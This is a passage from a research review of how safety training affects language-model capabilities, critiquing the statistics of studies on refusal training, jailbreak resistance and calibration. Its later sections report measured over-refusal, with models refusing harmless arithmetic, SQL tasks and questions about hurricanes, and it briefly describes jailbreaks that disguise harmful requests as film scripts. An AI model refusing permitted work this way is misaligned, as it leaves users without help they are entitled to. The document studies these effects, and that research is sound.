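A paired test would have been even more sensitive. A 10-point drop on 200 questions is a net loss of 20 questions. If 30 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the probability of a result that lopsided by chance is about 0.2%. The drop would stop being significant at the 5% level only if more than half of the 200 answers had changed between right and wrong. So the large drops on IFEval and the 10-point drop on GSM8K are very unlikely to be noise. With 30 comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance, but not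 five large drops on the same test.

Together, the ten runs suggest that the loss is fairly general. If the training had no effect on instruction-following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and ten independent runs would all fall only about once in 1,000 attempts. But the runs were not independent, because they used only five models, one of them for three problems and three others for two problems each. If a baseline model happened to do unusually well on IFEval, every method tested on it would seem to lower the score. Counting each model only once raises the probability that all the scores would fall by chance to one in 32.

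The size of the average drop also suggests a real loss. Chen and colleagues give a range for the five large drops, and the other five were presumably smaller, so the average over all ten must be between about 5 and 10.5 points. Even if all the runs on the same model shared the same error, the average would be uncertain by only about 4 points either way, so a 5-point average drop would still indicate some loss. The calculation is rough because all ten runs used the same 200 IFEval questions, and an unlucky selection would have affected every run.

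A plausible reason for the loss is that a model that learns to ignore instructions hidden in a document, or to resist pressure from a user, may also start ignoring legitimate instructions. One of the AI agents warned in its plan for reducing deception that training a model to ignore text added to a question would conflict with instruction-following, because a harmless request about format is also added text. The agent included extra training examples to prevent this, but the method reported for deception was still among the five with large drops. The lost points may therefore reflect a change in which instructions the model obeys more than an inability to follow them. In either case, a user who asks for a 100-word answer is less likely to get one.

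The search may have made the problem worse. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem, and those that passed the gate were ranked by safety score alone. A method that gave up 10 points on IFEval for a better safety score lost nothing in the ranking. That could explain why half of the reported methods landed just inside the limit, although the paper doesn't test this.

An equivalence test would have been useless with so few questions. Even at the 5.2% flip rate from compression in Singh's data, the 90% interval on 200 IFEval questions extends 2.6 points either way, so a model whose score had not changed would fail a test with a 2-point margin. The flip rate here must have been at least about twice as high, because a net loss of 9.5 to 12 points requires at least that percentage of answers to flip. At a flip rate of 12%, a 2-point margin would take about 1,855 questions, more than three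 times as many as IFEval contains.

Chen and colleagues recognize most of this. They report the IFEval losses in an appendix and write that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". That description is accurate and more cautious than the one in the abstract. The gate was a reasonable choice for its main purpose, since it had to run within minutes for each of many hundreds of methods. But only ten methods made it into the main results, and running the full tests on those ten would have taken little compute. The full MMLU and GSM8K would have given much more precise results. The full IFEval would have confirmed or refuted a 10-point loss, but at a flip rate of 12% it could not support a margin smaller than about 3.7 points.

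## Controlled experiments on models before and after safety training

Several research groups have tested models before and after safety training to look for capability losses. In reasoning models, they found some losses large enough that they would have shown up even on a short benchmark. Other methods appear to have caused almost no loss.

### Preference training

Lin and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), tested a model repeatedly during preference training. As the reward rose, the model's translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Its common sense improved at first and then declined, so a single test of it could have made the training look better or worse depending on when it was run.

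They treated the losses as forgetting and tried several standard remedies, including early stopping and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The remedies reduced the losses but also lowered the reward, so some of the protection may have come from doing less preference training. A fair comparison between two methods therefore has to report both the reward each one achieved and the losses it caused.

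*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) notes that averaging the weights of different models also reduces the alignment tax. The paper reports that its method achieves higher rewards by merging at every training step instead of once at the end.

### Refusal training on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, making five passes through 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every response has the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the responses contain long reasoning written by another reasoning model. The table gives percentages, and its first row shows the ordinary chat model from which s1.1-32B was made.

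| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe on this test, but left it worse at mathematics and science than the chat model it came from. SafeChain halved the harmful answers with much smaller losses in capability, and those losses are less certain. The drop on AIME is three problems out of 30, and the 95% interval for GPQA-Diamond runs from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 3. Only the 4.2-point loss on MATH500 is larger than the noise, by a narrow margin.

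Huang and colleagues also ran GPQA-Diamond on two other reasoning models of the same size. Training on DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8.1 points, but that of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by only 1.0. The researchers conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety, but one training method and two datasets are too little evidence for that. LIMO-32B's score also fell after SafeChain without any gain in safety, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

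They suggest that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the training text was close to what the model would have written itself.

### Rewriting the training data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training a model, they had it rewrite the reasoning and refusals in the safety data in its own words. If a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original text instead. Their main experiments used s1.1-7B and three datasets: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 (whose responses contain reasoning based on written policies) and R1-ACT (whose responses begin with an assessment of whether the request is harmful). MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

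| Safety data | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 81.4 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 26.6 | 10.2 | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 71.1 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 20.1 |
| STAR-1 | 66.3 | 54.3 | 31.3 | 11.0 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 69.7 | 64.4 | 34.8 | 7.6 |
| R1-ACT | 35.2 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 4.3 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 60.0 | 59.0 | 31.3 | 18.9 |

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the model still responded safely to 96.3% of harmful requests, compared with 99.5% without rewriting. But average accuracy after training on the rewritten datasets was still 9 to 16 points below the original model's.

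GSM8K, the easiest of the four tests, would have shown the loss in all six cases, because the smallest drop was almost 10 points on 1,319 problems. GPQA-Diamond would have been a worse choice despite being much harder. After training on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, the model got only four fewer of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions right. The original model scored just 15 points above guessing on that test, so its score had little room to fall.

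Some of the MMLU-Pro scores are below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so, like the Thai scores in *ACTR*, they are poor measures of knowledge. The original s1.1-7B also scored low, at 28.7%, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, and long reasoning may often have used them up.

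Training on more of the original DirectRefusal data lowered accuracy further, to 56.6% with 100 examples and 16.4% with 600. In a second experiment, rewriting all 600 examples raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. However, the 29.0% came from training on 600 unrewritten examples, which seems to be the same condition that gave 16.4% in the first experiment.

The discrepancy between the two papers is larger still. Both teams trained all the weights of s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. Huang and colleagues' version scored 48.8% on MATH500 afterwards, while Xie and colleagues' version scored 74.4%. The two papers' scores for the original model differed by only one point. Whether randomness in the training or a difference in the testing caused the 26-point gap, it shows that a single run is not a reliable measure of how much a method reduces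 capabilities.

### Changing fewer weights

LoRA leaves each original matrix of weights **W** as it is and adds the product of two much narrower matrices:

**W**′ = **W** + (α/r) **BA**

Training adjusts only **B** and **A**, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. At rank 1, every row of the change is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

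Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that a model can learn to refuse by changing its weights in only a few directions. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, the changes in most layers had an effective rank of about 40 to 100. The extra changes might be what interferes with reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal, then tested them on AIME, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, averaging over eight answers per question.

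LoRA, even at rank 1, made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning scores close to the original ones. The 14B model lost a little on programming and the 8B model a little on AIME, while the 7B model improved across the tests. These results come from plots that show each model after every pass through the training data, with no version chosen in advance. A developer has to choose one version to release and might not choose the best.

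Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analyzed a simplified mathematical model in which training on one task damages another. In this model, the damage grows with the number of surplus directions (the rank beyond what the new task needs) and shrinks as the original skill uses more directions. Teaching a simple behavior like refusal to a model with a complex skill like reasoning should therefore do little harm, while LoRA should help less if the skill at risk is simpler. They tested this on a model whose main skill was following instructions, and LoRA was no longer effective. This exception matters because instruction-following fell under all ten methods found by Chen and colleagues' AI agents.

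Xie and colleagues trained a model with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the original weights to save memory. Training on the original DirectRefusal data preserved the model's reasoning but, puzzlingly, made it no safer. Its scores on three safety tests were the same, to the decimal, as before training, which suggests that the training had barely any effect. With the rewritten data, the same procedure produced safe responses to 98.7% of harmful requests and an average reasoning score of 59.2%, compared with 57.8% before training. This is the most encouraging result in their paper because there was no measured loss in average reasoning, but it comes from one small model.

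### Training on the model's own answers

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as a scene in a film script. They compared two methods, using 100 harmful requests. In the older method, BCT, researchers record how the model refuses the plain request, then fine-tune it to give the same refusal to the disguised version.

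In their own method, OPCT, the model answers the disguised request itself. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, scores every token of that answer. The training then tries to reduce

δₜ = log π(yₜ | disguised request, earlier tokens) − log π₀(yₜ | plain request, earlier tokens)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen copy and yₜ is the token. If the model starts to write a phishing script, the frozen copy gives those words a low probability, because it would have refused, and the difference is large. The model always learns from text it wrote itself, which should keep it closer to its usual way of writing.

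The table shows scores before and after the jailbreak training, in percent. IFEval counts a prompt as correct only if the model followed every instruction in it.

| Model | Test | Before | BCT | OPCT | Change with OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GPQA-Diamond | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.4 | +2.5 |
| | MATH-500 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 | −0.6 |
| | IFEval | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.4 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 | −19.2 |
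| | MATH-500 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 | −21.6 |
| | IFEval | 84.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA-Diamond | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 | −5.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 | −2.2 |
| | IFEval | 74.1 | 10.2 | 62.1 | −12.0 |

OPCT did less damage than BCT, with an average loss of about 9 points instead of 36. It was also an effective defense, since an attacker trained against each model succeeded on 94% to 100% of harmful requests before OPCT and on at most 1.2% afterwards.

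But "minimal capability degradation" is not a fair description of these results. Qwen3-8B's scores fell by about 20 percentage points on both GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, and all three models lost 8 to 16 points on IFEval. All five drops are well outside the noise. The title fits Han and colleagues' other experiments better. When they trained gpt-oss-20b to stop agreeing with users' mistakes, its scores stayed within about 7 points of the originals with OPCT but fell by 15 to 35 points with ordinary fine-tuning. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct to mention safety hazards caused no measurable loss with either method. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their three tests don't cover programming, long documents or conversation quality.

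Loss of knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason gpt-oss-20b collapsed under BCT, since its 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond is also far below what guessing would score. In the experiments on agreeing with users, Han and colleagues found that some training examples for gpt-oss-20b had lost their reasoning section, which taught the model to skip reasoning and made it collapse. They removed those examples and retrained the model. A similar problem may have caused the collapse in the jailbreak training.

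BCT also used a learning rate ten times as high as OPCT's, so part of OPCT's advantage may come from taking smaller steps. Every run used LoRA at rank 32, so LoRA alone is not enough to prevent a large loss.

### Protecting reasoning during training

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to stop safety training from working against reasoning in the first place. They used reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests and reasoning problems. At each step, the method calculates two gradients, **g**ₛ for safety and **g**ᵣ for reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

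**g**ₛ (corrected) = **g**ₛ − (**g**ₛ · **g**ᵣ / ‖**g**ᵣ‖²) **g**ᵣ

For example, if **g**ₛ is (−1, 2) and **g**ᵣ is (1, 0), the dot product is −1 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2), so the safety update no longer pushes against reasoning. This guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps, and only for the kinds of reasoning in the training problems.

The table shows scores before and after the training for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. LiveCodeBench's programming problems are much harder than HumanEval's.

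| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.00 → 33.33 | 56.67 → 56.67 | 66.67 → 70.00 |
| MATH-500 | 79.80 → 77.80 | 92.80 → 93.06 | 94.00 → 93.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.25 → 13.86 | 39.76 → 33.73 | 50.00 → 51.20 |
| HumanEval | 65.24 → 71.95 | 89.63 → 90.24 | 88.41 → 90.24 |
| MMLU | 41.41 → 40.02 | 48.62 → 50.41 | 67.65 → 64.55 |

The averages changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points, much better than the results of ordinary refusal training in the earlier studies. But they don't quite justify Sun and colleagues' claim that the method is "effectively eliminating the safety tax". The 14B model's MMLU score fell by 3.1 points. The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.63% to 85.29% on MMLU, its only general test in the main results. If they ran all of MMLU, both drops are too large to be due to chance.

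A more basic problem is that the training also rewarded correct answers to mathematics, programming and general knowledge problems, which probably improved the models' skills and hid some of the harm from the safety training. When Sun and colleagues left those problems out, the 7B model scored 2.2 points below the original on MATH-500 and 9.6 points below it on LiveCodeBench. The results with those problems included therefore don't show that the safety training left capabilities intact, although mixing in reasoning problems is a sensible way to protect a model and may satisfy a developer who only cares about the finished product. The evidence that the gradient correction helps is weak, since removing it lowered the two scores by only 2.5 and 1.2 points, which could be noise.

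In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used a different method, ESPG, on a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B. ESPG makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores each copy's answers, and moves the weights toward the copies that did best. It also pulls the weights back toward their original values to limit how far the model can drift. After training on only 30 prompts, the share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the number of mathematics problems the model solved fell from 186 to 185 out of 200.

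That is a promising result, but the interval for the change in mathematics runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 5. The model trained with GRPO, a more common reinforcement learning method, solved ten fewer problems than the original and gave nearly as many unsafe responses. Latif and colleagues warn that the two methods used different training sets and that they trained each model only once.

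### Training, prompts and filters

People who complain that safety measures make models worse may be noticing the effects of something other than training. In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared seven defenses against jailbreaks, only two of which changed the models' weights. The researchers used 570 questions from MMLU and required answers in a particular format.

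The largest losses came from changes to the prompt. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 31% to 2% with one added text and to 3% with another. But GPT-4's accuracy rose from 77% to as much as 82% with some of the added texts, perhaps because it wrote out longer reasoning. A filter that looked for suspicious prompts had no effect on accuracy.

Mai and colleagues tested fine-tuned defenses on three models:

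- Llama 3 went from 66% to 62%, which is within the noise for 570 questions.
- Vicuna went from 48% to 49%.
- Mistral-v0.2 jumped from 18% to 50%. When Mai and colleagues read its answers, they found that it had become better at using the required format, not more knowledgeable.

The accuracy test is especially easy to misread for Llama 3, because after the same training the model also refused 95% of a set of harmless requests that sounded alarming.

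### What predicts the size of the loss

The training data seems to matter most. Rewriting the DirectRefusal responses while keeping the same harmful requests raised s1.1-7B's score on MATH500 from 10.2% to 65.6%. How well the data suits the model probably matters too. STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's MATH500 score by 27 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment, but it lowered the score of a DeepSeek model of the same size by only 2.4 points in Sun and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the s1.1 models learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples, which could make the skill easier to disrupt. Differences in the training settings could also explain the gap.

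Small updates, LoRA, training on the model's own text and mixing in reasoning problems were each associated with smaller capability losses. Most studies changed several of these at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Model size is a poor predictor of how much capability a model loses in safety training. After training on the original DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B lost an average of 63 points across GSM8K and MATH500, while s1.1-32B lost 27. This fits what Bai and colleagues found in 2022, when small models lost more than large ones. But the losses Sun and colleagues measured don't shrink steadily with size. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model did best on mathematics and science. It was also the only one of the three that didn't write out its reasoning before answering, so the training may have had less to disrupt.

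Harder tests do not always show larger losses. In Sun and colleagues' results, the 7B model solved ten fewer problems on LiveCodeBench after safety training but one more on HumanEval, so the easier HumanEval alone would have hidden a possible loss. Ten problems out of 166 could be chance, though six other safety-trained versions of the same model also scored below the original on LiveCodeBench. In Xie and colleagues' results, the larger drop was on the easier test. After DirectRefusal training, s1.1-32B fell 36 points on GSM8K and 18 on the harder MATH500.

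Testing different kinds of ability may be more useful than choosing hard questions. BCT lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's scores on GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 by less than 2 points each, so researchers who ran only those two difficult tests would have missed a 39-point drop in instruction-following.

### Lost or hidden ability

A model can score lower without having lost an ability. Kotha and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning shifts this inference toward the tasks in the new training data. A model trained on refusals might then treat an unusual chemistry question as another request to refuse, even though it retains the relevant knowledge. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Kotha and colleagues showed that a different prompt can bring back a seemingly lost capability.

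Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by training models on artificial data. They found that the first few steps of training on a new task can disrupt a model's ability to apply what it knows to an old task, without erasing the knowledge. Freezing the lower layers greatly reduced this disruption, and brief training on a few old examples can reverse it.

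Some of the ability that models seemed to lose in the safety experiments was probably still there but hidden, including in gpt-oss-20b, whose performance collapsed. After DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B did better on competition problems (74.4% on MATH500) than on school arithmetic (58.1% on GSM8K), which is odd because competition problems are usually harder. Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern after W-DOOR training.

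We can't confidently attribute all of the lost scores to hidden ability, because the main results of these studies come from standard prompts and don't include an attempt to recover the scores. Qwen3-8B's 38% on GPQA-Diamond after OPCT could reflect weaker scientific reasoning, shorter reasoning, or reasoning that ran past the token limit. A researcher could try to separate these by using different prompts, allowing more tokens, and retraining the model briefly on a few ordinary problems. If the score came back after a few dozen examples, the developer could repair the model easily; otherwise, the loss would be much more serious.

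### The missing comparison

Most of these experiments have no matched control, so the losses they measure combine the effects of the safety content with those of any further training. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on 1,000 harmless questions with very short answers might also make it reason less. If so, much of the "safety tax" from DirectRefusal would come from training on short answers.

Xie and colleagues' rewriting experiment comes closest to separating the effect of safety content from the other effects of training. The original and rewritten versions of DirectRefusal contain the same requests and lead to similar levels of safety, but training on the original lowered the MATH500 score by 71 points, while training on the rewritten version lowered it by 16. More than three quarters of the loss therefore came from how the responses were written, not from teaching the model to refuse. The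 remaining 16 points could come from the safety content or from five rounds of training on a narrow set of examples, and only an experiment with a matched control could distinguish between them.

A control is just as necessary when the results look good. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the right comparison would be a model trained on the reasoning problems alone. If that model improved by 4 points and the safety-trained one by 1, safety training would have reduced the gain by 3 points even though every published score rose.

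### Whether the tax could be zero or negative

The best argument that safety training need not reduce capabilities is that refusing is simple to learn. Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught it with rank-1 changes to the weights. Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to raise the average share of safe responses from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Learning something so simple shouldn't have to reduce a model's mathematical ability, and the large losses in these experiments would then be side effects of crude training that better methods can avoid.

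This is plausible for refusing openly harmful requests, but less convincing when the model has to make fine distinctions. After training on the ten examples, the same models refused about half or more of a set of harmless requests that looked dangerous. Resisting disguised requests also seems harder to teach without hurting performance, judging by how much Qwen3-8B's performance fell after OPCT.

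*The case for a negative alignment tax* cites OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, as its strongest evidence. According to the essay, rewarding each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer improved both its abilities and its resistance to jailbreaks. If so, teaching a model to think carefully could make it both safer and more capable.

But reasoning alone doesn't make models safer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, training Qwen-32B-Instruct to reason raised its share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing their weights. All four gave more unsafe answers with reasoning on, although the increase for the largest model was within the noise. Any double benefit would have to come from training models to reason about safety, as *SAVeR²* does.

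Some models scored slightly higher after safety training, including the 7B model that Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained with LoRA and the 1.5B model that Sun and colleagues trained. These gains could reflect a negative tax, but they could also come from noise, better formatting or practice on reasoning problems. To show that safety itself made a model more capable, a researcher would have to find that the model beat a matched control.

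## Losses that the usual tests do not measure

Most controlled experiments on safety training have tested mathematics, science questions, programming and instruction-following. A model could keep its scores on all of these and still refuse more harmless requests, become surer of its wrong answers, or do worse in languages other than English. Before-and-after comparisons give clear evidence that safety training increases refusals. For most of the other changes, the evidence is about post-training as a whole, which covers everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, much of it unrelated to safety.

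### Refusals of harmless requests

XSTest, an early and widely used test of over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand in 2023. In 2024, Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, which has 80,000 harmless prompts that a language model generated from alarming words. Researchers often run only a subset of about 1,300 that even strong models tend to refuse. Both tests also include harmful prompts, because a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score for over-refusal.

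Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, started with a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed. They retrained it to refuse harmful requests through either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They also mixed in either about 22,000 harmless general instructions from a public dataset or 248 harmless "matched" requests, made by deleting the harmful part of the harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused, except in the last column, which shows the share of harmful requests it still answered.

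| Training | Chat requests | SQL tasks | GSM8K | Hard OR-Bench | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuning, general examples | 57.2 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, matched examples | 21.1 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, general examples | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched examples | 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 9.7 |

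After fine-tuning with general examples, the model refused almost every school arithmetic problem and database task. Safety training almost certainly caused this, since ordinary instructions with helpful answers would not teach a model to refuse arithmetic. A developer who ran GSM8K would have noticed the low score at once, but it would have looked like a loss of mathematical ability.

The reinforcement learning results are more worrying for someone who relies on the usual tests. With general examples, the model refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts but no arithmetic problems, so GSM8K would not have revealed these refusals. The hard prompts were selected because models find them the most difficult, so ordinary users would have met refusals much less often. On everyday chat requests, refusals rose only from 5.0% to 6.7%.

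Xue and colleagues attribute the spread of refusals to "refusal triggers", harmless features of harmful training requests that the model learns to associate with refusal. For example, a training request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents also links refusal with filing cabinets, documents and requests for an explanation. To test this, they rewrote the harmful training requests as harmless ones that kept most of the wording. After fine-tuning, one model refused 71% of these, up from 4%, even though training gave harmless examples four times the weight of harmful ones. When the rewritten requests kept only the general subject, it refused 45%, up from 2%.

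Lu, Xu and colleagues also found, in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), that refusals of dangerous prompts and of prompts that only look dangerous rose together during training. The effect reached even innocent-looking prompts. Partway through safety training, a small model had about a 10% chance of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms. A test that takes only the model's most likely answer would miss a tendency of that size.

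Both teams counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that such searches miss some refusals by fine-tuned models, and that the number they miss depends on each model's style. It uses an AI judge instead. The largest differences in the table are too big for this to matter, but a change of two or three points could come entirely from models wording their refusals differently.

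### Why some multiple-choice tests cannot register a refusal

Lu and colleagues compared five ways of making Qwen2.5-7B safe without too many refusals. Depending on the method, the model answered between 34% and 71% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, while its MMLU accuracy stayed between 70% and 72%. (They give no scores for the model before training, so these figures compare the methods with each other.)

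MMLU scores barely moved because of the scoring method. The scoring program gives the model a question and compares the probabilities that the next token will be A, B, C or D. If the correct letter has the highest probability of the four, the program marks the question correct, and the model never writes a reply. Suppose the next token has a 99% chance of being "I", as in "I can't help with that", a 0.6% chance of being B, and a 0.4% chance of being one of the other three letters. A user would almost always get a refusal, but the program compares only the four letters and records B. A model could therefore refuse every question in a conversation and still keep its MMLU score.

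A test that asks for a written answer has the opposite problem, because it usually counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Using both methods on the same questions can help separate refusals from lost knowledge.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *The Alignment Veto*. They asked 26 models 864 survey questions about life and values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with those of residents. When a model refused, they looked at the probabilities of the permitted answers at the point where the refusal began. On 29 sensitive questions, such as those on gender equality and religious tolerance, these answers matched the surveys slightly better than the answers models gave without refusing (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). Lack of knowledge was therefore not the main reason for the refusals. They also found that strengthening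 or weakening a refusal direction in a model's activations moved its refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, and that removing the direction made the model answer.

They also followed one model, OLMo-32B, through three stages of post-training. It refused 9% of the sensitive questions at the first stage, 19% at the second and 36% at the third, while the match between its remaining answers and the surveys rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then stayed there. This fits their view that training blocks knowledge without erasing it, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The stages taught the model much more than safety, and it answered a different set of questions at each one, so the score would not show a loss of knowledge on the questions it had begun to refuse.

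### Virology, biology and computer security

Safety training seems most likely to damage knowledge close to the subjects it targets, and these subjects make up very little of a general benchmark. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, of which 166, or 1.2%, are about virology. If a model's accuracy on virology fell by 30 points, it would get about 50 more questions wrong, and its overall score would fall by

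30 × 166 / 14,042 = 0.35 points.

The drop is less than half of the 0.8 points that the full MMLU could reliably rule out, assuming that safety training flips as many answers as compression does. Some researchers give each of the 57 subjects equal weight instead of each question, but the drop would still be only 0.53 points.

Reporting virology separately would make a 30-point drop obvious, since the 95% interval for a drop of that size on 166 questions extends only about 8 points either way. But with the same flip rate, 166 questions are too few to reliably rule out a loss smaller than about 7 points.

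The unlearning experiments by Ataee and Triantafillou provide a real example. RMU lowered the model's score by about 17 points on the three neighboring subjects, which together have 410 MMLU questions. If every other subject had stayed the same, the full MMLU score would have fallen by about 0.5 points. The safety training clearly caused the loss on those three subjects, and nobody intended it.

Exam questions are also a limited guide to professional work. A virologist may need help planning a vaccine experiment, and a security engineer may need to test whether an attack works on their own company's network. These requests share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones. Xue and colleagues note that "inject", "drop" and "execute" are everyday words in database programming but sound dangerous elsewhere, which may explain why their fine-tuned model refused 99% of the SQL tasks. Their experiments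 don't include requests from working biologists or security engineers, so they don't measure how often safety training hinders such people. Measuring that would require harmless requests written by professionals, and someone to check both whether the model answered and how good each answer was.

The quality of answers matters because newer safety training may replace refusals with partial help. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training based on whether the answer is safe, so the model can help with the safe part of a risky request. A search for refusals would count a cautious overview as an answer even if a biologist found it useless. The paper also makes an unusually well-controlled comparison between two copies of a model that had the same amount of safety training and differed only in its type. This can show which type works better, but measuring how much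 either one reduces the model's capabilities would require a third copy with no safety training.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Calibration helps people decide which answers to check, but most benchmarks record only whether the answer was right. Researchers usually take a model's confidence from the probability it gives to its answer. They sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

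ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Suppose a model gives half of its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of those right. It gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0, or 10 percentage points.

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU. The average gap between them grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 afterward.

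Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six open models. Average MMLU accuracy rose from 68.1% before post-training to 72.9% after it, while calibration error rose from 6 points to 22. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have reported a clear improvement. The sample was probably small, since most of the accuracies match whole numbers of right answers out of 285, but that would not explain a 16-point increase in calibration error. Post-training accounted for about 13 of the 16 points, and the chat format for the rest. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, their calibration error also rose after post-training, from 39 points to 61.

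In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 trivia questions. The post-trained models made 10 to 35 times as many errors with at least 95% confidence. An increase is believable, but its size is uncertain, because Qwen3-8B has 1,768 such errors in one table and 924 in another. They attribute the vast majority of the increase to changes in the weights, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. Removing the chat format cut one post-trained Llama model's confident errors from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for its base model, so the format caused about 85% of the increase. In the other two models they tested this way, it caused about half of the increase in one and two thirds in the other.

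None of these comparisons isolates safety training. Other experiments suggest that the training method matters more than whether the content is about safety. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning penalize a model according to the probability it gave to the correct text. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, it can reduce the penalty by becoming less confident. Preference training and reinforcement learning don't reward this correction. As the theory predicts, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO was much worse calibrated than the original or a version that had only supervised fine-tuning.

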